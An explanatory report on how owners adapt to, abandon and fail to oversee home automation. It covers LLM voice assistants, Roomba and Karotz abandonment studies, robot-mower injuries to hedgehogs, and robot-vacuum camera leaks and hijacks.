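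Owners sometimes forget what to say to a voice assistant. One interviewee, who had nearly 50 devices, found it hard to remember what each was called. If an owner named a light "Hue 7" two years ago, the assistant may not recognize it as "the lamp by the window". Giving devices obvious names is one of the few preparations that help with voice control.

Other commands fail however carefully people phrase them. One participant could ask for a live picture from a camera but couldn't move the camera by voice. Another spent a long time troubleshooting before becoming resigned to "just using the app". A third, whose television kept getting commands wrong, gave up on it for a long time before replacing it.

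The survey collected answers only once, so it can't show whether people gradually used fewer commands. One detailed account suggests what use can look like after such a reduction. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), the German journalist Martin Thalberg writes that he had used Alexa for years, with several Echo speakers around the house. Its limited understanding had often annoyed him, but he found it useful for switching lights, setting timers and alarms, adding to a shopping list and playing the radio. He suspected that many people had bought it as a remote control for their home.

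An owner who keeps to five commands that work will rarely see the voice assistant fail. The Swiss households likewise rarely saw their Roomba fail in the bathroom, because they hardly ever ran it there.

### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

In 2025, Amazon and Google began replacing their older assistants with ones built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With these, people should no longer have to learn the right phrases. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes the old Google Assistant as functional rather than natural, and the new one as more conversational and better at understanding what is happening in the home.

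The new assistants seem to understand people better. A reviewer at Consumer Reports had found the old Alexa so unreliable that he started moving his whole smart home to other systems, but he thought Alexa+ understood him much better. After understanding a request, though, an assistant still has to find the right device and get it to respond. According to the technology site Forkast, Consumer Reports found that the controls in Alexa+ were still buggy, and reviewers on The Verge's podcast thought Gemini for Home felt slower than the assistant it replaced.

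Thalberg switched Alexa+ off after a week. He thought Amazon had made Alexa smarter but spoiled exactly what used to work well. He is only one owner, but his complaint fits how he had used the old version. Someone who mostly turns lights on and off gains little from better conversation and loses a lot if Alexa controls the lights less reliably.

Google's users made similar complaints through the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) reported that people were still unhappy despite the improvements. TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’* described users' anger about missing and broken features. By the end of October, Google was releasing a patch that *Gemini acting funny?* (Diaz, 2026) called huge. Two weeks later, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*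 (Keverenge, 2026) reported that seemingly simple tasks such as turning off the bedroom lights or setting a timer had become "recurring headaches".

Some faults were of a new kind. Keverenge reported in *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (2026) that in September the conversational mode on some speakers was picking up its own voice and treating it as a person's. When somebody set a timer, the speaker confirmed it aloud, and the confirmation started another timer. Repeating or rephrasing the request wouldn't have helped, because the speaker had understood it the first time.

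*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google had fixed two other faults by late November. Gemini sometimes lost track of the conversation, so a person who had just turned off the living room lights couldn't simply ask for them back on. It also sometimes replied that nothing was playing when somebody asked it to stop the music.

The music fault did little harm because anyone in the room could hear that the answer was wrong. A similar fault would matter more with a heater or a door lock in another part of the house, where the assistant's answer might be the owner's only information. A fluent wrong answer may also be more convincing than the old assistants' replies that they hadn't understood.

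By then Google had finished rolling out faster responses to common commands for people in its early-access programme, and Keverenge noted that some users were starting to like the new assistant. Google plans to retire the old assistant from home devices in August 2027, so owners who prefer it can't keep it indefinitely.

These reports show what went wrong but not how often. People with working lights have little reason to post about them, and a company's list of fixes doesn't include the number of homes affected. A study that counted failed commands in the same homes before and after the switch would settle much of the argument.

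Someone who has spoken to a machine in short, fixed phrases for ten years may keep doing so with a new assistant and never find out what it can do.

### Where mistakes are hardest to notice or undo

Owners of all these machines learn what causes trouble and try to avoid it, but they do so in different ways.

| Machine | What owners adapt | How a mistake usually shows | How to put it right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
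| Robot vacuum | Floor, furniture and cables | A stuck robot, an alert or visible dirt | Free the robot or run it again |
| Learning thermostat | The schedule and their own adjustments | Discomfort, if somebody is home | Change the setting and check the schedule |
| Automated rule | The wording and number of rules | Something happens at the wrong time, or doesn't happen | Find the rule responsible and rewrite it |
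| Voice assistant | Phrases, device names and choice of commands | A wrong response within seconds | Repeat the command, or use a switch or app |

Mistakes are probably hardest to notice when a thermostat heats or cools an empty house. Nobody is there to feel the temperature, and the energy bill doesn't separate the waste from the household's other use. A rule that fails to act can be just as hard to spot. People may not notice that the door hasn't locked itself at eleven, though they do notice a light that comes on at three in the morning.

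A door unlocked by mistake is also the clearest example of an error that owners may be unable to undo. They can lock it again in a second, but that won't bring back anything stolen in the meantime. Most mistakes by a thermostat or voice assistant are easier to reverse, though wasted energy can't be recovered and a frozen pipe would be expensive to repair.

Correcting a learning thermostat can also change how it behaves later, which is mostly not true of ordinary robot vacuums. A vacuum carried out of the bathroom will normally drive in again the next day, but if somebody turns down a learning thermostat because the room is too hot, the correction may become part of its schedule. The household then has to undo the mistake and also check what the thermostat has learned from the correction, which few of the owners in the follow-up were still doing after a year.

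## Why do owners stop using these machines?

Abandonment means no longer using a machine that one still owns or could still use. It usually happens gradually. An owner skips a few runs, the robot stays on its dock or goes into a cupboard, and months later somebody realises that nobody is using it. The Swiss study is a good source for the reasons, because its researchers kept interviewing people who had lost interest.

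### Nine Swiss households after six months

Fink and colleagues ran the study from March to October 2011. They found households by word of mouth, email and a school newsletter, and chose a varied group of 15 adults and 15 children. They planned five visits to each home: one about a week before the Roomba arrived, one to deliver it, and others two weeks, two months and six months later. At each visit they interviewed the household together for an hour or more. They completed 44 of the 45 interviews, missing one because a family moved abroad after five months.

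By the end, three households had adopted the robot and ran it routinely, for example every morning when they left home. Four used it occasionally and said they would not buy one, but all four wanted to keep it. The other two had stopped using it after an early disappointment and had not tried it again.

Two of the occasional users are hard to classify. The researchers put the 71-year-old woman in this group, although she had stopped using her Roomba completely after about three months. If she is counted among those who stopped, the nine households split into three groups of three. The researchers also counted the family that moved abroad as an occasional user, without a final visit to confirm it. Even if it is right that only two households stopped, a sample of nine is compatible with a true abandonment rate anywhere from about 3% to 60% among similar households.

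The low rate of adoption surprised Fink and colleagues, who had recruited only people with some interest in a robot vacuum.

### What separated the groups

Before they saw the robot, the people who later rejected it had a better overall impression of it than those who later adopted it, with average ratings of 5.7 and 4.5 out of seven respectively. Afterwards, the adopters rated it higher.

| Average rating out of seven | Adopted the robot | Used it now and then | Stopped |
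| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall impression, before seeing it | 4.5 | Not reported | 5.7 |
| Overall impression | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Usefulness | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Impact on the household | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Ease of use | 6.7 | Not reported | 5.9 |

Fink and colleagues suggest that the robot disappointed people with high hopes and pleasantly surprised those who had expected little. This is plausible, but one of the two households that stopped using the Roomba was headed by a father with a background in robotics, and the researchers thought his expectations were more realistic than anybody else's. With only two households in the group, one enthusiastic child could also have shifted the group's average a good deal.

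People who stopped using the robot still rated its ease of use at 5.9, so they did not stop because it was hard to use. The gap between adopters and rejecters was nearly three times as wide for usefulness as for ease of use. But the ratings can't show whether finding the robot less useful led people to stop using it, since people who have already put it away have a reason to call it useless.

Cleaning habits did not predict which households would adopt the robot, though the researchers had expected them to matter. They sorted the households into "spartan" cleaners, who barely noticed dirt, "minimalistic" ones, who did what was necessary, "caring" ones, who vacuumed several times a week, and "manic" ones, who cleaned almost constantly. One of the two spartan households adopted the robot and the other stopped using it, and the same was true of the two manic households. The man who lived alone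 had needed a monthly phone alert to remind him to vacuum, yet he ran the robot daily, while a family that vacuumed every day tried it a few times and then refused to use it.

Pets may have mattered more. Neither of the two households that stopped had pets, while five of the other seven did. Pet owners have more hair to pick up, but they also received a different Roomba model, designed for pet hair, so either could explain the difference. The pattern could easily be chance, and the 71-year-old woman's case weakens it further because she had a dog.

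### Reasons people gave

Six of the nine households did not find the robot useful, because they didn't feel it made the home cleaner or saved them time. Some had never learned to let it finish a run and were unwilling to put in the effort.

The diaries suggest that owners may have underrated how much the robot did. People used their ordinary vacuum in 17% of cleaning tasks before the Roomba came and in 8% after six months. The robot may have replaced some of the vacuuming in these homes. But the researchers suspected that taking part in the study had made people vacuum more than usual at the start, which would produce a drop even if the robot had replaced no vacuuming.

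Other obstacles had little to do with cleaning. Three homes lacked sockets in the living room, and in two of them the sockets were too high up the wall for the charging station's cable to reach, so the robot couldn't recharge itself where people wanted it to work. Some people also didn't want a vacuum cleaner on show. The mother in the family that moved abroad objected to having one beside the dining table when friends came over, because it looked "too much like work".

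One woman believed that nobody could clean as well as she could, and she refused help from her husband, a cleaning service and the robot. Better suction might not have changed her mind. The man who lived alone kept using his robot partly because of other people. Colleagues who had seldom talked to him began asking about it, and he invited some of them home to see it.

### Reasons change with time

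A much larger home study used a talking robot instead of a vacuum. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) put 70 robots into homes for six months and asked people, through questionnaires and interviews, why they refused to use them or stopped. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and has to do something they need for them to keep using it.

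*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) describes interviews with 21 of the participants in a study of the Karotz robot, an internet-connected plastic rabbit 30 centimetres high that read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. The researchers interviewed them two weeks before the robot arrived, on the day it came, and two weeks, one month, two months and six months later.

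The number of interviews at these six points was 21, 21, 18, 17, 13 and 7. Some of the people who were no longer interviewed had stopped using the robot, but others may have dropped out for different reasons, so the fall from 21 to 7 is not an abandonment rate.

As the numbers fell, people in the interviews talked less about exploring what the robot could do. The researchers sorted 1,663 remarks by the kind of experience they described, and the share about exploring fell from 21% two weeks after the robot arrived to 1% at six months. Remarks about daily routines rose from almost none to 9% over the same period. People who had finished exploring therefore needed another reason to keep using the robot. One 22-year-old in a student residence had tried most of the programs by then and said the robot was more like a toy, which "at a certain point" becomes boring.

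Participants often compared the Karotz, a rabbit-shaped robot, with a smartphone or tablet. Anyone who already had one of these could get the weather forecast without the robot, which helps to explain why usefulness mattered so much later on. A robot vacuum faces weaker competition because the alternative is to do the vacuuming yourself, so an owner who is bored with it may still use it to keep the floor clean.

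Most of the people who still saw benefits at six months valued the robot's company more than its practical functions, which doesn't fit the general conclusion well. Seven interviews are weak evidence, but people may stop using a robot because it isn't useful, and keep one for reasons unrelated to usefulness. The families Zhao and McEwen revisited likewise kept a reading robot for years after they had largely stopped reading with it.

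The timing also depends on who has the robot. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) followed 321 children aged eight and nine who had a small toy robot called Cozmo at home for eight weeks. Their acceptance of it fell most after two to four weeks. The main reasons for not playing with it were other toys and a lack of motivation. Few children rejected Cozmo outright. Some alternated between using it and leaving it alone, so a robot that has been idle for two weeks may not have been abandoned.

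### Devices that people chose themselves

The researchers chose the machine in the Swiss and Karotz studies, but Koehler, Lazar and colleagues (2015) let people choose their own in *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices*. They asked 17 participants, recruited at a technology company, to name a personal goal and buy up to $1,000 worth of smart devices to help them reach it. Most picked a health or fitness goal and bought wearable devices, such as step counters and posture sensors. About two months later, the researchers asked what had happened to 49 devices, including 14 that people had borrowed, found or bought with other money.

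| After about two months | Devices |
| --- | --- |
| In use at least four days a week | 10 |
| In use for something basic, such as telling the time | 5 |
| Not in use, but the owner planned to go back to it | 11 |
| Not in use, with no plan to go back | 22 |
| Not yet delivered | 1 |

Koehler and colleagues put abandonment at almost 80%, but they count a smart watch worn as an ordinary watch as abandoned, along with every device whose owner meant to return to it. Of the 48 devices that had arrived, people had put aside 33 (69%) and had given up for good on 22 (46%). The true figure is probably closer to 69% than to 46%, because it is easy to intend to return to a device and never do so.

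Participants gave three main kinds of reason for stopping. They thought the device suited somebody else, such as an athlete or an older person. They didn't know what to do with the data, or already knew what it showed. And they resented the upkeep, especially the charging. One man said, "I forgot to charge it one day, and I haven't charged it since." Others stopped after a holiday, and some of them were relieved to be without the device.

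Low upkeep could keep a device in use even when it did little good. Three of the six activity trackers still in regular use were the same model, which ran on a coin battery and needed no charging. One woman kept wearing hers because she forgot it was there, and she rarely checked it. A robot vacuum that docks itself has some of this advantage, but loses it if somebody has to clear the floor before every run.

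These devices were mostly wearables, and their users had technical jobs and had not paid for them, so the percentages don't carry over to household machines. Koehler and colleagues cite a report with higher figures for activity trackers, in which more than half of owners no longer used theirs and a third stopped within six months. Those figures are also for wearables and are more than ten years old, so they are a poor guide to how many robot vacuums go unused today.

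The study's researchers also ask whether long-term use is always the right aim. One participant stopped counting his steps because he had learned roughly how far he walked each day. A woman with neck pain thought a posture sensor had improved her posture a good deal, and she had stopped wearing it. Both had benefited from their devices before they stopped using them. Similarly, a household could look at a thermostat's energy history for a month, find a better setting and no longer need the history, but it would still need a vacuum because dust keeps building up.

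### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Whether stopping is a mistake depends on what the machine could have done. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, a psychologist and a Honeywell engineer, distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, and researchers still rely on the distinction. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that people fail to monitor it or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without enough regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the result.

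Switching a machine off is therefore part of using it, and the Danish parent who left the vacuum off until somebody could check the floor was using it well. The Nest owner who trusted his thermostat partly because it lit up when he reached for it came closer to misusing it.

Some household machines fit Parasuraman and Riley's description of automation "abuse", which tends to make people's roles, in their words, "by-products of the automation". Bainbridge had made a similar argument about the tasks that automation leaves to people. Verne's patrols for fallen apples were one such by-product. In a factory, a manager imposes the machine on an operator. At home, the buyer usually fills both roles, unless one partner buys the robot and the other has to clear the floor for it.

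Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Even a fairly accurate detector can give frequent false alarms when the fault it detects is rare. Suppose a robot's brush starts to jam in 20 of every 1,000 runs. The robot warns its owner in 18 of those 20, but also in 5% of the 980 runs where nothing is wrong, so 49 of its 67 warnings are false.

- True warnings: 18
- False warnings: 0.05 × 980 = 49
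- Share of warnings that are true: 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%

The owner turns the robot over, finds a clean brush nearly three times out of four, and soon stops looking. The manufacturer could make the detector less sensitive. If it then caught only 14 of the 20 jams but gave false warnings in 1% of the good runs, about ten warnings would be false and 58% of all warnings would be true. The owner would have more reason to trust the warnings, but the detector would miss six jams instead of two. Parasuraman and Riley argue that designers often make this trade-off without considering how rare the fault is.

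The Nest's Auto-Away function treated an occupied house as empty, an error a little like a false alarm. One man came to distrust the function and left it off for good, so he also lost whatever it would have saved when he was out.

### When is giving up a mistake?

Owners have good reason to stop using a machine when they have tried it as intended and its drawbacks still outweigh its benefits. A family with high door sills, many small rooms and fringed rugs may rightly decide this after a week. Someone who dislikes the noise may also be right to stop, since practice won't make the robot quieter.

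Stopping is more likely to be a mistake when the trial was too short. Suppose setting up a robot and learning its habits takes three hours, all in the first fortnight, and the robot then saves 25 minutes a week. An owner who gives up after two weeks has spent the three hours but not yet saved any time. The robot would need just over seven more weeks to make up those hours, and by six months the owner would be seven hours ahead. But if the household gets used to a daily run that takes more time each week than the old weekly vacuuming, the robot never makes up the three hours, and an owner who cares only about time would be right to stop.

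People can also stop using a machine because of weak evidence against it. One man in the study by Koehler and colleagues had used a heart-rate monitor to learn how to manage his anxiety around other people. He then heard that the device was inaccurate, felt cheated and stopped relying on it, although he had not checked the claim and the readings had not seemed far off to him. He probably lost little, because he kept the techniques he had learned, but an owner who stops using a good robot after reading a bad review could lose more.

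Owners who give up on a good robot tend not to correct the mistake, because they get no further evidence about the robot once it is in a cupboard. Those who keep running a bad robot see it fail repeatedly and may eventually change their minds. The two Swiss households that stopped never found out whether a second try would have gone better. If a manufacturer later fixes a navigation fault with a software update, the people who stopped using the robot because of that fault are the least likely to notice.

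Continuing to use a machine can also be a mistake. One participant in the wearables study still put on his activity tracker every day out of habit, although he no longer looked at the data. This took him almost no time, but using a robot out of habit would waste much more if it needed ten minutes of tidying a day.

An easy way to guard against both errors is to run the robot as the manual advises for two months, then leave it off for two weeks. If the household misses it, it is worth keeping. If nobody notices until the dust shows, they can at least decide deliberately whether to go on using it.

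### What the maker finds out

Manufacturers learn that some owners have stopped using a machine when they return it, but the four Swiss households that used their robots now and then wanted to keep them. In a sales report, they would have looked like satisfied customers. They had paid nothing for the robots, so wanting to keep them was weak evidence of satisfaction, and none of the households would have bought another. A sales total also wouldn't show how many robots were still running.

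Makers of robots that report their runs to a server could find out more, because they can see when the runs stop. But the records don't show why. The robot may be broken, its owner may have moved in with somebody who has a better one, or the family may be on holiday. One household in the Atlanta study ignored its Roomba for four months and then began to run it regularly. A company that counted 90 days without a run as abandonment would have misclassified that household.

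Usage records can also mislead a company. The man who wore his tracker out of habit would have looked like a loyal user in its maker's records. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* compared children's reports of their use with observations, and found that the reports captured the general pattern well but were less suited to measuring use precisely. A company would need to check its logs to find out when people stopped using a machine, and then ask them why.

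Based on their interviews, Fink and colleagues made several suggestions for designers, including that people should be able to try a robot at home without risking the purchase price. Some participants had thought about buying a robot vacuum before the study but had not wanted to spend so much without knowing what it could do. Makers could also learn from such trials who returns the robot.

### When the maker gives up first

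Sometimes a company stops supporting a machine that its owner is content with. In October 2025 Google, which owns Nest, ended support for the earliest Nest Learning Thermostats, including the 2011 model that Yang and Newman had studied. Owners could still set the temperature and schedule on the thermostat itself, but it no longer worked with the phone app.

Much of the Nest's appeal was that owners could control it by phone. Without the app, the thermostat still heats and cools the house on schedule, but owners can't check on it when they're away, so they have lost much of their ability to oversee it.

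Fourteen years is a long life for consumer electronics, but not for a thermostat, which many people expect to last about as long as the boiler. An owner who replaces a working thermostat because its app is no longer available isn't making a judgment about the thermostat itself. Losing the app gives households that never used it no reason to replace theirs.

iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan to hand the company to its main manufacturer, the Chinese firm Picea. The filing did not itself switch any robots off, and iRobot said that it expected its app to keep working. How much an owner has to fear from such a change depends on the age of the robot. A Roomba like those in the Swiss study has no app to lose, but Fink and colleagues noted that it needs new brushes fairly often if it runs every day, so its owner depends on somebody continuing to make them.

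A newer Roomba can clean at the press of a button, but its owner uses the app to set no-go zones and choose rooms. If the company shut down the app's service, the robot might still run well but need its owner to shut doors and lift cables, as owners did in 2007. Some owners would do this, and others would stop using the robot.

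## Which failures can owners not detect?

An owner can usually detect a failure that interrupts the machine's task, leaves a trace in the home and clearly comes from the machine. A robot vacuum getting jammed under the sofa meets all three conditions. An owner may need a deliberate check to find a failure that lacks one of them, and even an attentive owner may never detect one that lacks all three.

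| Failure | Does the task stop? | Is there a trace at home? | Can the owner tie it to the machine? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A vacuum jams on a cable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A vacuum leaves sand deep in the carpet | No | Yes, but out of sight | Only by testing the carpet |
| A thermostat cools an empty house | No | Yes, in its history | Yes, if somebody looks |
| A mower injures a hedgehog at night | Not always | Sometimes an injured animal | Rarely |
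| A stranger watches through a robot's camera | No | Often none | Rarely |

Closer attention would help owners detect the failures involving the sand and the thermostat, but it would do little for those involving the hedgehog or the camera, because owners can't see most of the evidence.

### What robot mowers do to hedgehogs

Hedgehogs come out at night, often feed on garden lawns, and tend to curl up when threatened. To find out what happens when a robot mower reaches one, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They tested each mower on four sizes of hedgehog, from dependent young to large adults, in three positions: back to the mower, belly to the mower, and standing up facing it. That made 12 tests per mower and 216 in all.

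No mower detected a hedgehog before touching it, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. Many nudged the animal and turned away. Others drove over it, though a safety sensor sometimes stopped the blades before they broke the skin. In 45 tests the blades wounded the hedgehog, with injuries ranging from small punctures to severed legs and a partial decapitation.

In another 36 tests, the mower passed over a small juvenile without visibly injuring it, because the animal fitted beneath the blades. The researchers excluded these tests from their comparisons, so the 45 woundings came from 180 tests, or one in four. They also set every mower to its highest cut to spare the test lawn, and at a lower setting the blades might have reached more of the juveniles.

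Seven models never wounded a hedgehog, while four accounted for 30 of the 45 woundings. Brand was a poor guide to the risk, since one Honda model wounded none in 12 tests and another wounded eight in nine tests.

| Feature | Tests with a wound, mowers with the feature | Tests with a wound, other mowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
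| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) | 44 of 151 (29%) |

Pivoting blades fold away when they hit something harder than grass, whereas fixed blades stay exposed. A skid plate shields the blades from hard objects. The evidence for the skid plate is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because all four models with one were Husqvarnas and may have been safer for other reasons. Every mower with front-wheel drive also had pivoting blades, so any apparent benefit of front-wheel drive may be due to the blades. The evidence for pivoting blades is stronger, since all five fixed-blade models wounded at least one hedgehog, but the Honda that wounded eight in nine also had pivoting blades.

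A live hedgehog might get out of the way if it runs rather than curling up. Hedgehogs can run at up to 50 metres a minute, and Husqvarna told the researchers that its mowers reach between 21 and 39. The tests also can't show how often mowers and hedgehogs meet.

### The injured animals that people find

German rescue centres see some of the hedgehogs that garden machines injure. For *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, Berger (2023) used a closed Facebook group to collect reports from 71 care centres, covering 370 hedgehogs with cuts over 16 months. Berger estimated the age of the wounds from photos and descriptions. Maggots, for example, suggested that a wound was at least eight hours old, because fly eggs take at least that long to hatch.

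About a third of the 370 hedgehogs had wounds less than 12 hours old. Another 166 had older wounds and 54 had healed ones, so at least 60% had gone without help for more than half a day. Carers had 115 put down because their injuries were so severe, 60 died in care and 120 survived. The fate of the other 75 was unknown or still open. At least 47% therefore died, or 59% of those whose fate Berger knew.

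These reports can't give an injury rate for Germany because many large rescue centres did not take part. Injured hedgehogs also usually hide, so people probably never find many of those that die. Reports rose between 2022 and 2023, which Berger took as a sign that injuries were becoming more common, but some of the rise could be because more people had heard about the group.

Berger also could not establish which tool had caused each wound, and string trimmers can cut hedgehogs too. Part of the evidence against robot mowers is that Berger found no drop in the number of freshly injured hedgehogs turning up on Sundays. German noise rules ban other powered garden tools on Sundays and at night but exempt robot mowers because they are quiet, so the number should fall on Sundays if the other tools were mainly responsible.

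The differences between days are weak evidence at best, and they were small enough to be chance. A hedgehog found on Sunday morning may have been injured by a trimmer on Saturday evening, and people find more animals at weekends because they spend more time in their gardens. The tests on dead hedgehogs show that some mowers can cause wounds like these, and some probably do, but these records don't show how many.

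### Why the owner doesn't find out

An owner asleep indoors has almost no chance of noticing when a robotic mower injures a hedgehog. The mower may nudge the animal, cut it and drive on, and the lawn looks normal in the morning. By then the hedgehog may have crawled under a hedge, or a fox may have eaten it. If a neighbour finds it a week later, neither of them can tell which mower injured it, or whether a mower did.

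Verne looked for fallen apples three times a day because apples stopped her mower. If a mower injures a hedgehog and keeps going, its owner has no such reason to look.

Owners can prevent injuries to hedgehogs more easily than they can detect them. Rasmussen and colleagues advise owners not to run mowers at night and to check the lawn for animals before mowing. This should avoid most encounters, though hedgehogs are sometimes active by day. When Berger published the German figures in December 2023, owners in Germany could legally run a robot mower at any hour. Petitions for a night-time ban had failed, partly because of a lack of public interest and of data on injuries. Local rules may have changed since, so owners should check them.

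A mower that runs by day is on the lawn when children want to play there, which is one reason an owner might have chosen to run it at night. A household that switches to daytime mowing has to keep people away from the blades, but it can see when someone gets too close.

### Leaks and break-ins

Many robot vacuums have a camera, and some also have a microphone. If a stranger gets access to them, the robot can keep cleaning as usual. Three cases since 2022 show how few signs of this access an owner may have.

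Private images from robot vacuums have leaked without a break-in. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that iRobot collected images from test versions of its Roombas and passed them to outside firms, whose workers labelled objects in them to train the robots' software. In 2020, workers in Venezuela shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet and others showed a child. The magazine thought others had probably leaked too.

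The leak became public because someone passed the screenshots to the magazine, which published its investigation in December 2022. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, one of the labelling firms. iRobot said that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. It also said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not say whether it would tell other testers.

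The testers knew from a sticker on the machine that their robots had cameras, but they couldn't see where the images went. The agreements that several of them showed the magazine did not mention that other people would look at the images, although iRobot said that separate terms covered such tests. One tester, who worked in IT and monitored his own home network, had understood that somebody would label the videos, but he objected that a contractor had been able to take them out of the system. Even with his unusual level of knowledge, he had no way of noticing that the videos had been taken.

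In May 2024, strangers took over at least three robot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes a robot in Los Angeles that chased a dog while the intruders shouted abuse through its speaker, and one in El Paso that kept broadcasting racial slurs until its owners unplugged it. The total number of victims is unknown.

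In the third case, in Minnesota, the owner nearly detected the intrusion at the first signs. According to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked*, he heard strange noises, opened the app and saw that somebody was using the camera and remote control, but he put it down to a software glitch. He changed his password and restarted the robot. It soon started moving again and shouting slurs, and he put it in the garage for good. He was grateful that the intruders had been so obvious, because they could have watched his family in silence.

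A hacker can watch through a robot vacuum's camera without the owner noticing, as the Australian journalist Fell (2024) showed in *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera*. With an Ecovacs owner's consent and help from the security researcher Dennis Giese, Fell watched through the vacuum as the owner made coffee in his office kitchen. The warning sound that should accompany camera use did not play, the robot cleaned normally, and the intrusion left no trace on it afterwards.

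Giese had warned Ecovacs about the weakness in December 2023 and heard nothing until he went public the following August. The company then told users they need not "worry excessively". It later agreed to fix the problem, and promised an update for this model in November 2024. The company had not warned the owner before Fell rang him. The intruders may have used a different weakness in May.

The largest known exposure came in early 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he found he had access to nearly 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes. Instead, he reported the problem to the technology site The Verge.

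In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI gives a somewhat different history, writing that it found the flaw itself in late January, before two researchers reported it. It fixed the flaw with updates that required no action from owners, and said it had found no evidence that anyone misused their data. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), Azdoufal shared an email in which DJI promised him $30,000 for one of his discoveries.

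DJI's statement about misuse is better evidence than an owner's impression, because the company can examine its own servers. But it is still the company's own account, and Romo owners have nothing to check it against, because an outsider could have seen their living rooms without changing anything in them.

Owners found none of these weaknesses through ordinary supervision of the robot. The weaknesses became known because reporters received leaked screenshots, intruders announced themselves, or researchers and tinkerers went looking. The known cases are therefore likely to be the conspicuous ones, and three takeovers in a month are very weak evidence of how many people have watched undetected.

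### What owners believe their devices send

Even when a device works as its maker intends, owners are often wrong about what data it collects, and they can be too suspicious as well as too trusting. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) summarises a laboratory study in which about 30% of users believed that their devices did not collect personal details such as their name and date of birth, when they did. But 58% thought that a device kept their data forever, when it deleted the data after a time.

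According to *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications* (2020), half of the voice assistant owners in an earlier study did not know that manufacturers stored their recordings. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) cites a study in which only a few of 116 smart speaker users had ever deleted a recording. These findings are old, and years of publicity may have made owners better informed.

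Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy*, interviewed 11 smart home owners and found that they were unaware of how much devices without a camera or microphone could reveal. *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) had already measured the traffic from four smart devices. The amount of data each one sent rose and fell with what people were doing at home, which revealed their activities even though the content was encrypted.

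The data can also go to companies that owners have never dealt with. In *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild*, Mazhar (2020) analysed traffic from more than 200 American homes and found that contact with outside advertising and tracking services was common.

In a field study by Khatun and colleagues, 35 people installed a program that listed where their own devices sent data and how often. Beforehand, 11 agreed that their devices handled personal data in their interests, and 15 disagreed. After at least five minutes with the report, 28 said it had mostly confirmed their expectations.

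Somebody who expected the worst and found it could also say that the report had confirmed their expectations, so this result may be less reassuring than it sounds. In a second study, with 132 people and simulated reports, the researchers dropped the same question because it fitted poorly with the other questions on trust. The 35 had also signed up for a monitoring tool, so they probably knew more than most owners. Another 117 people answered the first questionnaire but never completed the second, which suggests that few owners would keep up this kind of checking.

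A traffic report shows that a vacuum contacts its maker's servers, which an owner would expect, but not who can see the data there. So it would probably not have revealed the Roomba leak or the Romo flaw.

Some people know that a robot may record them and accept it. *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of attitudes to social robots at home, found that some participants were uncomfortable with the data collection but regarded it as inevitable. Telling these people more about the risk may change little unless they also have a practical way to reduce it.

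### Who could fix this?

Owners can take a few precautions themselves. They can mow by day, and the man whose vacuum camera Fell watched through now covers the vacuum with a dishcloth when it isn't running, though this doesn't block the camera while it cleans. Most of the useful changes are up to manufacturers, testing laboratories and governments.

Manufacturers could give owners clearer signals. The Ecovacs warning sound seemed to play only when somebody opened the camera through the official app, so it gave no warning of access by other means. A light that came on whenever the camera had power would be harder to bypass. But on a robot that navigates by camera, the light would stay on throughout every normal run and the owner would soon ignore it, so it would be informative mainly when the robot was supposed to be idle. It also wouldn't show what a contractor later did with the pictures.

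Safe defaults need less from the owner. A mower could ship with a daytime schedule that owners must change to mow at night. A vacuum could keep its camera images on the robot unless someone switches on remote viewing. These defaults protect people who never open the settings, probably including many who have stopped paying attention to the machine. They would not have protected anyone who chose to use remote viewing on a flawed system.

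Independent tests can reveal differences that buyers can't see, as the hedgehog tests did for the two Hondas. Security certificates have been less reliable. The Ecovacs vacuum in Fell's experiment and the DJI Romo were both certified to the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. Giese said the Ecovacs model failed at least five of the standard's 13 provisions. TÜV Rheinland, the German company that certified the Ecovacs model, insisted that its tests had covered the whole standard. It said the flaws Giese found fell under professional hacking, which the tests did not examine.

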